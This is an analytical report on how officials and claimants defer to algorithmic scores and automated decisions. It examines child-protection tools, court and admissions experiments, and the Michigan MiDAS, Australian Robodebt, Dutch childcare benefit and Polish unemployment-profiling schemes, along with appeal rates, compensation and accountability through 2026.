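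The one apparent case of deference came from a practitioner who had said that even five warning flags wouldn't guide her decision. Snow then described a child with five flags whom the practitioner had met and found no reason to worry about. The practitioner said she would investigate immediately, because five flags were "very significant". Snow notes that this may have been caution about children rather than trust in the tool. Snow found no worker who had closed a case she was worried about because the score was low, which would be better evidence of deference.

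Combining tool and judgement did not remove bias. Seven of the nine also showed what Snow considers biased reasoning. Several said they would treat a low-risk boy more cautiously because a nearly identical case the week before had turned out to be abuse. Snow calls this recall bias, though she accepts they might have been learning from the earlier mistake. Some practitioners were also comfortable with their tool because it usually confirmed what they already thought, which could lead to selective adherence. But one said that when a familiar family was reported again, the score reminded her to ask whether she was about to dismiss the report out of habit.

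These are interviewees' own accounts of their behaviour, and some were hypothetical because two of the four sites weren't yet using their tool in everyday practice. Managers had also told some staff not to base decisions solely on the tool, so an interviewee who did so had a reason not to say so. Interviews with thirteen people can show that officials use scores in several ways, but not how common each way is among officials generally.

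More recent interviews concern language models, which produce text instead of a score. In *Fault Lines* (2026), public-sector staff in Britain said that colleagues tended to rely on AI outputs without much reflection. One interviewee described a social worker who had used Copilot, an AI assistant, to summarise an assessment. When she read the summary, she found that it "called out something completely different". If she had not read it, the person being assessed might have received the wrong care plan.

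A wrong summary is in one way harder to catch than a wrong score. An official who sees a score usually has the file too, but one who reads a summary may never open the file and so miss the facts that contradict it. The social worker's story shows that checking can work, but not how often it does, because people tell such stories about the errors they caught.

Experimental evidence on language models is more general. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that people do not discount the models' advice enough. Those who are unsure of an answer still become more accurate on average, because the model is right more often than they are, but they also become too confident. For example, a benefits officer might ask for payslips when she is 60% sure of an overpayment but stop the payment when she is 95% sure. If a model's fluent answer raises her confidence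 too far, she may do more harm even though she is right more often than before.

### Courts and admissions offices

Studies of real decisions outside welfare mostly find that scores have little effect. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges who receive predictions of reoffending or failure to appear in court. In the first randomised trial of such a tool, covering 1,891 cases, judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates were no different from those of judges without it. In Virginia, the scores' effect on sentences shrank over time. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 19,545 applications to a selective American university, in which admissions officers were randomly shown a score from one of two similarly accurate models. Where the models disagreed, seeing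 the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, though, so the margin of error also allows for a rise of roughly a quarter in an applicant's chances. A small average effect can also hide selective use. Lee and colleagues describe a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges more often overrode the recommended default to impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants.

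### What a vignette leaves out

Survey participants have no queue of cases, and they can read the contradictory evidence in seconds because it appears next to the advice. A busy official, such as a hotline worker, may have to search several databases to find it, and so has more reason to accept the output without checking. Experiments therefore probably understate deference, especially the kind in which officials never look for the evidence.

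Participants in experiments also don't face blame if a child dies. A child protection worker who closes a report with a score of 20 leaves a record that an inquiry could use against her, so real staff may follow high scores more than participants do. Fear of missing a child in danger also makes staff reluctant to rely on low scores, so experiments may overstate how readily they would close a case because of one. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) presents a formal model of such pressure, in which a recommendation changes how a person values the possible outcomes as well as what she believes. A mistake may then feel worse to her if she made it against the advice.

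Experiments that test people alone could overstate or understate deference. They would overstate it where teams are free to disagree with a score, as in Douglas County, because a colleague can point out a new injury that the score ignores or an old report that no longer matters. They would understate it where managers count overrides, as staff in Allegheny believed theirs did, because colleagues and supervisors add pressure to agree with the score.

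When people see a recommendation also matters. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* cites two studies in which people followed recommendations more when they saw them before forming their own view. Trail's participants gave their own answer first, so his design probably understates the influence of a score that appears as soon as an official opens the file. His design is closer to Allegheny's practice of asking screeners for a rating before showing them the score.

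Selective adherence is probably stronger at work than in a survey. Survey participants often guess that a study with minority names is about discrimination, and they have time to correct themselves. An official with forty files to read has less time, and a biased decision may not look suspicious on its own.

The experiments tell us least about people judged by an algorithm, because the participants were deciding about someone else. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, in which benefit recipients were more sceptical of AI decisions than other people. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust in AI, even when the researchers paid them to guess accurately. Experiments on the general public may therefore overstate how much claimants trust automated decisions.

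## What happened when benefit agencies automated eligibility and fraud decisions?

Some benefit agencies have let software accuse people of fraud or demand money from them without an official looking at the case, whereas in experiments a person always sees the advice before deciding. Schemes in Michigan, Australia, the Netherlands and Poland failed in different ways. Officials' trust in computers played little part in some of them, although critics often cite these schemes as proof that such trust is excessive.

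Sometimes no official judged the individual case. Such absent review can't show deference by front-line staff, because they never saw the output. In unquestioning review, an official handles the case but accepts the output without checking it, which is deference. In managerial neglect, the people in charge learn of a fault but keep using the system, whether or not they trust its output.

| Scheme | Who decided | What the evidence shows |
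|---|---|---|
| Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MiDAS | Software alone in more than 20,000 cases; staff had some part in about 28,000 more | Absent review, and possibly some unquestioning review |
| Australia's Robodebt | Software calculated and sent the debts during the online phase | Absent review and managerial neglect |
| Dutch childcare benefit checks | Officials, with a risk model as an aid | Discriminatory decisions, with unquestioning review possible but unproven |
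| Poland's profiling of the unemployed | Job-centre counsellors, who could change the software's category | Some unquestioning review, and managerial neglect |

### Michigan: fraud findings without an investigator

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud, as FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) explains. According to Bridge Michigan, a news site, MiDAS's designers meant it to work without human oversight. Until August 2015, it could find a claimant guilty of fraud with no investigator involved.

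Many of the false findings came from averaging wages. Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week for the first six and a half weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the rest. Averaged over all 13 weeks, her $6,500 in wages comes to $500 a week, so she appears to have kept working while claiming benefits, and her truthful report that she had no wages looks false.

The agency later reviewed its old findings in two batches. In 2016, it reviewed more than 20,000 cases that the software had decided alone. *UIA Director Dale's letter to the OAG* (Dale, 2023), a reply to the state's auditor, put the system's error rate in fraud findings at 93%, a figure that probably comes from this first review. The second batch held about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified but in which staff had played some part. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance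 fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872 (47.5%). The agency had averaged quarterly wages in 72% of the reversed findings.

If the rest of the second batch had the same error rate as the part the agency had reviewed, the two batches contained more than 30,000 false findings of fraud. Bridge Michigan reports that the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims for improper payments. The two counts may cover different things, since one person can have several cases and not every flag leads to a finding.

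The second batch is the only part of the Michigan evidence that might show deference, because staff worked on these cases and almost half of the findings were still wrong. But the agency's phrase, "some level of staff involvement", could mean that an investigator read the whole file or that a clerk dealt with one letter. If agency procedures required staff to average quarterly wages, those who did so were following a rule rather than trusting the software. Showing deference would require evidence that staff had the weekly wages, or could easily have asked for them, and accepted the computer's finding anyway.

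The difference between 93% and 47.5% does not show that human involvement halved the error rate, because the agency did not divide the cases at random. Staff may have handled claims that had better evidence or came from people who had replied to the agency's letters.

The agency stopped the automatic fraud findings in August 2015 but kept the system, and it said that only trained staff would make such findings from then on. This addressed the lack of human review, but Michigan's Auditor General concluded in 2016 that the agency still needed to explain better to people why it was accusing them of fraud. A claimant who doesn't know that the agency averaged her wages has no reason to send in the payslips that would clear her.

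### Australia: a debt made by division

Australia's Robodebt scheme checked the income reported by people on benefits nationwide against their tax records. They reported their income to the Department of Human Services every fortnight, while the tax office held their earnings for the whole year. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, for each year of the scheme the department sent the tax office a file of people who had received a welfare payment or owed the department money, along with some of their partners. The tax office matched these people to its pay records and sent the file back. The department could then divide a person's annual earnings evenly across the fortnights and compare the result with what the person had reported.

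For example, a woman might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, and claim benefit only while she is out of work. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year, which the scheme averages over all 26 fortnights, so it treats her as having failed to report A$500 in each fortnight without work. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income (a simpler rule than the real one), the department calculates that it overpaid her by A$250 a fortnight and demands A$3,250 that she doesn't owe.

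A woman who earned A$500 every fortnight would have the same annual total, and the average would be correct for her. The tax record doesn't show the difference between the two. Averaging is therefore unreliable for people with irregular work, who are especially likely to move on and off benefits. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, called the method "patently unreliable" in the preface to her report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

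How much staff could see and change depended on the phase of Robodebt. BTW Media describes a manual process that began in 2015, an online version from 2016 and later versions with more staff involvement. The Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in the online phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). The department sent out debts based on wrong or wrongly applied data without any review.

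As in Indiana, the person harmed by a mistake had to find it. Some people couldn't answer the letters because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department had markers on some records that should have exempted vulnerable people or got them extra help, but it applied them inconsistently, and they often lapsed.

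The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Not everyone paid, but the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

There is no error rate for Robodebt comparable to Michigan's. The summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that in 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt that relied even partly on averaging. All of those debts were therefore legally unfounded. Some of the people affected may still have been overpaid, but averaging could not show which ones or by how much. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* quotes the Commission as saying that the scheme traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe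 money".

### Managers who had the warnings

Robodebt lasted more than four years, although officials had doubts about its legality before it began. According to the legal journal LSJ's account of the Royal Commission's report, the Department of Social Services received legal advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Commission found no evidence that the department passed this advice to Human Services at the time. But in January and February 2015, Social Services did tell Human Services that the plan would need a change in the law. A brief to the human services minister on 16 January also identified a possible need for new legislation.

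Australia's Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the inquiry's findings by the financial regulator APRA. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected debts based on averaged income, but the department running the scheme kept issuing them. It did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop relying on averaged income alone. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that same year.

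Robodebt's output counted as proof against claimants who couldn't produce old payslips, but the managers' failure to stop the scheme isn't good evidence of automation bias. The warnings they received were about the law and the method, and anyone could check the method by hand. A manager could keep such a scheme going to protect a budget saving or a minister, or to avoid an argument, without trusting the computer.

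### The Netherlands: a risk model that used nationality

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. This case is closer to the experiments because officials made the decisions and the algorithm advised them. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports that the tax authorities relied on an AI decision aid that used nationality as a predictor. The resulting decisions discriminated against minorities.

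The Dutch risk model discriminated by using nationality as a predictor. Two families with the same income, childcare and paperwork could receive different scores because one of them held a foreign passport. MiDAS and Robodebt, by contrast, applied a bad calculation to everyone's wages, and critics of Allegheny County's tool object mainly to its use of records that reflect poverty.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc regard the scandal as an illustration of the biases they tested. It may well be one, but a discriminatory model can lead to discriminatory decisions even if officials check every flag. Suppose a model flags 200 foreign families and 100 Dutch ones from equally large and equally honest groups. Officials read each flagged file with the same care and, following their rules, accuse half of the flagged families in each group. They accuse 100 foreign families and 50 Dutch ones because the model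 flagged twice as many foreign families.

The Dutch benefits scandal shows that having an official in the process did not prevent discrimination, but it doesn't establish that front-line staff trusted the risk score. If officials had followed the score without question, they would have accused nearly everyone the model flagged, including families whose documents were in order. Under selective adherence, they would have accused flagged foreign families more often than flagged Dutch families with similar evidence. Telling these apart requires figures on how often officials cleared flagged families, broken down by nationality, rather than the total number of families harmed.

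### Poland: the right to change a category

Poland's profiling of the unemployed provides the most direct evidence about front-line staff, because the software recorded every time they changed its result. Local job centres used the software from 2014 to 2019 to sort people into three groups with different rights to training and other help. Every registered unemployed person had to be profiled, and anyone who refused lost their unemployed status. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that registered unemployment had passed two million in 2012, when the labour ministry began work on the reform.

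The tool used 24 questions. It took eight answers, including age, sex, education and time out of work, from the job centre's database, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. Each answer carried a fixed number of points, which the software added up into two scores, one for a person's distance from the labour market and one for readiness to work. The two scores together determined the person's profile.

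About two thirds of people were in the second profile, which gave them access to the widest range of help. Almost no help was available to the roughly one third in the third profile, because job centres rarely ran the special programmes meant for them. Someone put in the wrong category could therefore miss out on a training place or a subsidised job.

Counsellors could change the category if they typed a justification. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports from ministry figures that they did so in 0.58% of cases. About half of the counsellors had never changed a category. By comparison, staff in Allegheny County closed about a third of the reports that their tool labelled mandatory investigations.

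The Polish staff had practical reasons not to change the category. Writing the justification took time, and the ministry could inspect it. Counsellors also saw a green on-screen warning that the system registered all changes. In 2014, each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed people, and one short-staffed office profiled 60 to 70 people a day. By December, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per required question. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned a changed decision.

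These reasons point to two kinds of behaviour. A counsellor who accepts a category because she has no time to think about it is deferring, while one who thinks it is wrong but leaves it in place to avoid writing a justification is giving in to pressure, as some staff in Allegheny County did. The database record is the same in both cases. Sztandar-Sztanderska argues in *How Context Matters* (2025) that research on oversight has concentrated on people's mental limits and neglected conditions such as lack of time and the need to justify changes. Her study of the Polish tool identifies policy, the organisation, professional factors and the technology itself as influences on how well staff could oversee it.

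### How much deference is in 0.58%?

The rate at which counsellors changed the tool's category is hard to interpret without knowing how often they disagreed with it. If they thought the category was wrong in 5% of cases, they acted on only about one disagreement in nine, but if they thought it was wrong in 1% of cases, they acted on more than half.

*Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Are the algorithms misleading?), by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), reports a 2019 survey of one randomly chosen member of staff in each of 190 job centres. The survey asked what staff did when the automatic result seemed wrong. Of those who answered, 18% said they always corrected it, 40% usually did, 9% did so about half the time, 24% usually left it alone and 9% never changed it. A third therefore mostly or always let stand a result they believed was wrong, which suggests pressure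 to comply.

The majority's answers are harder to reconcile with a rate of 0.58%. Perhaps these counsellors seldom thought the result was wrong, either because it was usually reasonable or because they didn't have time to notice mistakes. They may also have exaggerated their independence. Timing could explain part of the gap, since the 0.58% comes from the first half-year and the survey took place five years later. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think changes probably became more common after the early months. In the meantime, the ministry had added a list of standard reasons so that changes would be easier to justify.

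Another explanation, which the database could not capture, is that counsellors could influence the category before the software calculated it, by choosing how to ask the questions and which answers to tick. The unemployed person did not see the list of answers. In the 2019 survey, 82% of staff said they reworded questions in at least half of their interviews, and 61% said at least half of their interviews involved situations the answer list didn't cover.

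Homelessness, for example, was not on the list of obstacles to finding work. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills" if she thought it was hygiene. Some counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score. A counsellor who has already steered the answers towards the profile she wants has no need to change the result, so her acceptance of it may reflect her own judgement rather than deference to the software.

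Practice also varied between offices. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that many staff let the computer make the final decision, while others treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment or adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. The Polish case is therefore evidence that staff accepted profiles without question, especially in the rushed first months, but the 99.4% acceptance rate overstates how often they deferred to the computer.

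### A ministry that took silence for approval

The ministry went further and treated the same low rate of changes as a sign that the tool measured what it was supposed to measure. In statistical documents that the Panoptykon Foundation obtained after winning a court case, the ministry accepted that the tool was working because job-centre staff had raised no mass objection to its categories. The same documents show that the ministry knew staff avoided making changes.

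This reasoning is circular, because the ministry made disagreement laborious and visible, then treated the fact that there was little of it as evidence for the tool. It had no other test of whether the categories were right. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the designers had not checked the scores against anything outside the questionnaire. They relied on Cronbach's alpha, a statistic for how closely the answers to a set of questions go together, which can be high even when the questions measure the wrong thing.

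The Polish tool had a more basic problem than the missing test. Its designers borrowed a method from psychology that assumes a hidden trait causes the answers, as mathematical ability causes a pupil's results on a set of sums. They treated distance from the labour market as the hidden trait and age, sex and education as some of its effects, but a person's distance from the labour market does not cause their age. An auditor also cannot look up someone's "employment potential", so nobody could count the wrong categories, and Poland has no error rate to compare with Michigan's.

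Staff were dissatisfied with the tool even though they rarely changed its results. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% said it should change. The state audit office found the tool ineffective and warned that it could discriminate, since single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to be placed in the third profile.

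Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the profiling scheme in the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the tool could use. The government abolished profiling in 2019. Because the case was about who had the power to make the rules, the court didn't have to decide whether the categories were accurate or whether counsellors had exercised any real judgement.

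### Compensation and accountability up to December 2026

Michigan agreed to reform its MiDAS system in 2017 and paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action, equivalent to $500 for each of the 40,000 people the system had wrongly flagged. That year, the agency also began working with the consulting firm Deloitte on a $78 million replacement. In the Netherlands, the government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021.

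Australia is still compensating people for Robodebt. The New Daily puts the original settlement at A$1.2 billion, but much of that was refunded or cancelled debts. Class action members received about A$112 million in settlement payments in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Their lawyers appealed in 2024, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, which makes the average A$3,800.

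People can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment of their loss. The law firm administering the settlement expected to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to begin paying individual assessments in mid-2028. The government has promised to exempt the money from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. Without the income-test exemption, compensation for a false welfare debt could have reduced someone's benefits. According to the Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, the affair has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, which is more than the scheme ever demanded from claimants.

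The people officially found personally responsible for Robodebt have been among those who designed and ran it. A public service taskforce found that 12 current and former officials had broken their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. The taskforce attributed 12 of the breaches to Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the Department of Human Services. Her breaches included failing to make sure that officials sought legal advice and creating a culture that kept people from properly raising problems.

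The Royal Commission also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC announced on 11 March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers while they were preparing a Cabinet submission in 2015, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. Both findings concern what officials told people who might have stopped or corrected the scheme, rather than misplaced trust in its software. The NACC cleared the other four, including Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison. It also concluded that there was too little admissible evidence to establish offences by Withnell or Wilson, who have both retired, according to The Point's *Robodebt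 findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026).

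## Do the people affected challenge automated decisions?

Most people did not appeal when an automated system wrongly accused or charged them. Appeals settled only about 7% of Michigan's fraud cases from the years when software could find claimants guilty. In Australia, about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached an independent tribunal. Most of the unchallenged decisions were wrong. Some claimants may have trusted the computer, but they had many other reasons not to appeal, and the limited evidence suggests that those reasons mattered more.

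### How few cases reached an appeal

Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed every fraud case from October 2013 to August 2015. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports that appeals had resolved 4,955 of these cases and that nobody had appealed the other 62,784. Among the unappealed cases, the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that its software had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that the software had passed to an investigator. About 44,000 false findings of fraud, or 70% of the unappealed cases, had therefore stood without a challenge. These are the final totals, which differ from the partial ones the agency gave during the review.

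The agency said that most of these claimants had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. Someone in that position may rightly accept that she owes money without realising that she can dispute the fraud penalty separately. A court ruling on FindLaw describes a man named Lucente, who conceded that he had wrongly received benefits for about four months after starting a full-time job. He said he learned that the agency had also penalised him for fraud only when he phoned to ask what he owed.

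Australians seem to have appealed even less often. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, which is more people than press reports usually give. He calculates that only 0.05% of the debts reached the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the outside body that could overturn them. The government had not labelled its Robodebt cases, so finding them meant searching tribunal files by hand for suspiciously steady fortnightly earnings. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned income averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. If each decision concerned a different debt, about 0.07% of the debts reached the tribunal, slightly more than Carney calculates.

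Neither figure includes requests for the department to reconsider, which people had to make before going to the tribunal. Nobody knows how many people made these requests, so the Australian share isn't directly comparable with Michigan's.

Welfare claimants in some places ask for hearings in large numbers. New York City had more than 130,000 requests for welfare hearings in 2007, about three times the number of small-claims cases there. *Gideon Meets Goldberg*, by Loffredo and Friedman, explains that the US Supreme Court, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, required states to offer a hearing before they stop someone's welfare payments, which may be one reason for the high number. Claimants who ask in time are trying to keep payments they still receive, whereas many Australians were disputing a debt that the government had already begun to collect. Interviews in *In the Fair Hearing Room* (2007) suggest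 that people who use these hearings are far from deferential. The interviewees saw the welfare bureaucracy as arbitrary and used hearings to resist it, and being heard mattered to them as much as winning.

### From the letter to the hearing

To contest a decision, a person has to find out about it, work out what is wrong with it, gather proof and file in time. No study covered here follows a group of claimants through all these stages, so we can't say how many give up at each one. But there is evidence that people get stuck at most of them.

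Michigan's auditor found that in 2014 the state's unemployment agency had failed to give proper notice to people accused of fraud through MiDAS, which kept them from appealing on time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Lillian Scott, for example, testified that she never received notices dated 9 May 2014 and learned of the accusation only when she phoned the agency in 2016. A university law clinic filed a protest for her in March 2018, but the agency refused it because more than a year had passed since the notices went out (Michigan Court of Appeals, 2022). The court gave her 30 days to file a late appeal, but the state's Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision (Michigan Court of Appeals, 2023).

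People can appeal without knowing that software was involved, but they then have a harder time working out what proof to send. Carney writes that some successful tribunal applicants knew by February 2017 that Robodebt was automated, and that any interested Australian could know by March 2018. Even then, the government kept the details of the method secret.

After the Royal Commission's report, Community Legal Centres Australia wrote that debt letters still gave little explanation of why or how a person had come to owe money. *Robodebt* (2022) reproduces a Senate committee report that quotes one recipient. Staff had told the recipient that "your circumstances have changed" when they had not, and the recipient asked, "How do you fight that?"

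Claimants who don't appeal may still believe the agency is wrong. *Administrative Justice in Public Welfare Bureaucracies* (2021) draws on interviews with 28 US welfare recipients who had their benefits cut for breaking work rules. Nearly all of them thought the penalty was wrong and knew they could appeal, yet recipients rarely use appeal hearings.

The sample is small, and these recipients could judge well because they knew whether they had missed an appointment or turned down a job. A person who receives a demand about casual earnings from several years ago may not remember them and may have no payslips, so she has more reason to assume that the government's records are better than her memory. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended bringing back a six-year limit on debt recovery, which would at least limit how far back people have to search.

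Appealing also takes time and often requires help. In most US welfare hearings, claimants represent themselves against trained advocates for the government, according to Loffredo and Friedman. During Robodebt, Australians had to go through two internal reviews before they could reach the tribunal, although the law required only one. The department allowed itself 49 days for a review and sometimes took much longer. Carney adds that officials often avoided or delayed the final decision people needed before they could appeal to the tribunal, so people had to keep arguing with the department or give up.

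Sending proof after the decision did not always help either. In 7.5% of the fraud findings that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed by May 2017, the agency was now considering information it already held but had received after its original decision. Someone had responded to the agency in those cases, but the fraud finding stayed in place until the mass review.

### Paying a debt is not agreeing with it

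Agencies sometimes treated compliance as agreement. In April 2017, an official from Australia's Department of Human Services told a Senate committee that the department did not review debts that people had begun to repay. "We accept it at face value," he said, according to Crikey (2017). Yet the department had encouraged many people to start repaying while they were still disputing the debt. Someone who followed that advice, intending to get the money back later, could lose the chance of a review that might have shown she owed nothing.

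Other people had little choice about paying. According to Kyrou, the department deducted money from current recipients' benefits, often seized tax refunds, and sent debt collectors after people who didn't reply. It also added a 10% recovery fee because it assumed the overpayment was the recipient's fault. The hundreds of millions of dollars that Robodebt collected therefore don't measure how many people believed their debts were real.

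In Michigan, many people neither appealed nor paid. The agency owed refunds in only 13% of the fraud findings it had reversed by May 2017, and it said that in many cases it had collected nothing on the penalty. People who ignore a demand may have thrown the letter away in disgust or never opened it. In the records, they look the same as people who read the letter, believed it and did not appeal.

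### What a high success rate can show

Claimants who did appeal often won. Open Minds reports that Michigan upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of MiDAS appeals, and Open Minds treats the other 92% as the system's error rate. But the people who appeal are not a random sample of those accused, because people who know they are innocent and can prove it have the most reason to appeal.

Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions and 200 are wrong. If 20 people appeal wrong decisions and eight appeal correct ones, the agency receives 28 appeals and loses 20 of them. So 71% of appeals succeed, although only 20% of all the decisions were wrong.

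Michigan is unusual because the agency later reviewed the unappealed cases too. It reversed about 44,000 of those findings, but would have reversed almost 58,000 if 92% had been wrong. Assuming that the agency and the judges applied similar standards, the success rate of appeals therefore overstated the error rate in unappealed cases. Counting only successful appeals would have been far more misleading, because it would have missed most of the false findings. Even if 92% of the 4,955 appeals succeeded, they corrected fewer than 4,600 findings, or about a tenth of the false ones that the state eventually identified.

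The success rate of appeals can also understate the error rate. In about a fifth of the roughly 545 decisions on income averaging that Kyrou counts, the tribunal accepted the method in the circumstances of the case. The government later cancelled all debts based on the method, so some people had probably lost appeals that they should have won. Appeals reveal errors reliably only when the tribunal understands the law and the claimant can supply the facts.

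Figures for ordinary debt appeals are even harder to interpret. Of 2,699 appeals lodged between March 2016 and March 2017, the tribunal set aside 960 debt decisions and changed another 132, a success rate of 40%, according to The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017). But most of these cases probably came too early to involve Robodebt. The rate was similar in Michigan, where judges reversed or modified the agency's decision in 41% of all the agency's cases in the year to September 2016. Evidently, many appealed decisions are wrong whether or not a computer made them, so a scheme's appeal record means little without the usual rate for comparison.

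### How much of the silence is trust?

People may leave an automated decision unchallenged because of trust, ignorance, fear, debt or the cost of appealing, and only trust counts as deference. Surveys are the best available evidence of how far claimants trust automated decisions.

The earlier finding that benefit recipients are more sceptical of AI decisions comes from experiments by Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), reported in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*. Participants chose between public servants and an AI system that decided benefit claims faster but wrongly refused more of them. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). In one comparison, the AI was a week faster and made 5% more false refusals. In a representative sample of 987 Americans, those answering for themselves would accept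 about 2.4 percentage points more false refusals for each week saved. Benefit claimants scored 5.9 points lower on the scale, on average, than non-claimants.

A second experiment, with 1,462 people in Britain, found a similar gap of 5.7 points. About half of the participants claimed Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Even when the AI was as fast and accurate as the public servants, the average answer was 45.4, slightly favouring the public servants. Dong and colleagues told some participants that they could ask for redress if the system wrongly refused them. They believed this, but it did not significantly change their preferences.

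Claimants were less willing than other people to let an AI decide, which counts against the theory that they stay silent because they trust computers. The gaps were small, about six points on a 100-point scale, and many claimants would accept a faster AI. The experiments also asked people to choose a decision-maker in advance, and someone who prefers an official might still assume that a computerised letter is correct when it arrives.

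People may also stay with whatever system they are given. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* describes a consumer survey in which participants tended to keep the type of decision-maker they were first assigned, especially if it was an algorithm. When the two were equal, 43% chose the algorithm, and 61% did so when it offered a lower cost or greater benefit. Benefit claimants have much more at stake than these consumers, but they might show the same inertia. If so, few would ask an agency for a human decision even where they could, and the agency could easily mistake their inertia for approval.

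The 28 interviews and the surveys suggest that trust explains only a minority of the cases in which people don't challenge a decision. But the interviews concern penalties that people could check against their own memories, and the surveys concern hypothetical choices. A direct test would be to ask people who received a MiDAS or Robodebt letter and did not appeal whether they had believed it. Deference is most likely for the partly correct decisions in Michigan, because claimants who knew they had been overpaid had some reason to believe the rest of the letter.

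### Families who cannot see their scores

A parent under investigation in Allegheny County has even less to contest than a person with a debt, because the county does not disclose the risk score. The Associated Press's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) reports that neither families nor their lawyers could find out what part the tool had played in a case. Robin Frank, a lawyer who represents parents in the county, said many people don't know the tool exists. Some of her clients asked whether the county was watching them because they used public assistance, and she couldn't tell them. She recalled that a judge once demanded a family's score, but the county resisted, saying it did not want the number to influence the case.

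The county's concern has some basis. Lawyers in Trail's experiment moved towards removing a child after seeing a high score, even though they already knew the facts of the case. Keeping the score from a judge prevents the judge from deferring to it. Erin Dalton, by then the head of the county's human services department, also worried that parents who knew their scores might stop using services they needed. She argued that the score matters less once a case reaches court, where both sides have lawyers and a judge weighs the evidence.

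Brian Chor, a child-welfare researcher at the University of Chicago, disagreed with Dalton about how much the score matters. He told the Associated Press that the decision to investigate is the most consequential one, because contact with investigators raises the chance that a child will be removed. A parent can contest that removal in court, but only after the investigation.

Secrecy also leaves it to staff to find errors. Allegheny parents could not have noticed when the software fault gave them the wrong score. Seeing the number alone might not have helped, since few parents could tell whether a 14 should have been a 9. They could more easily have checked the facts behind it, such as how many earlier reports the tool had counted.

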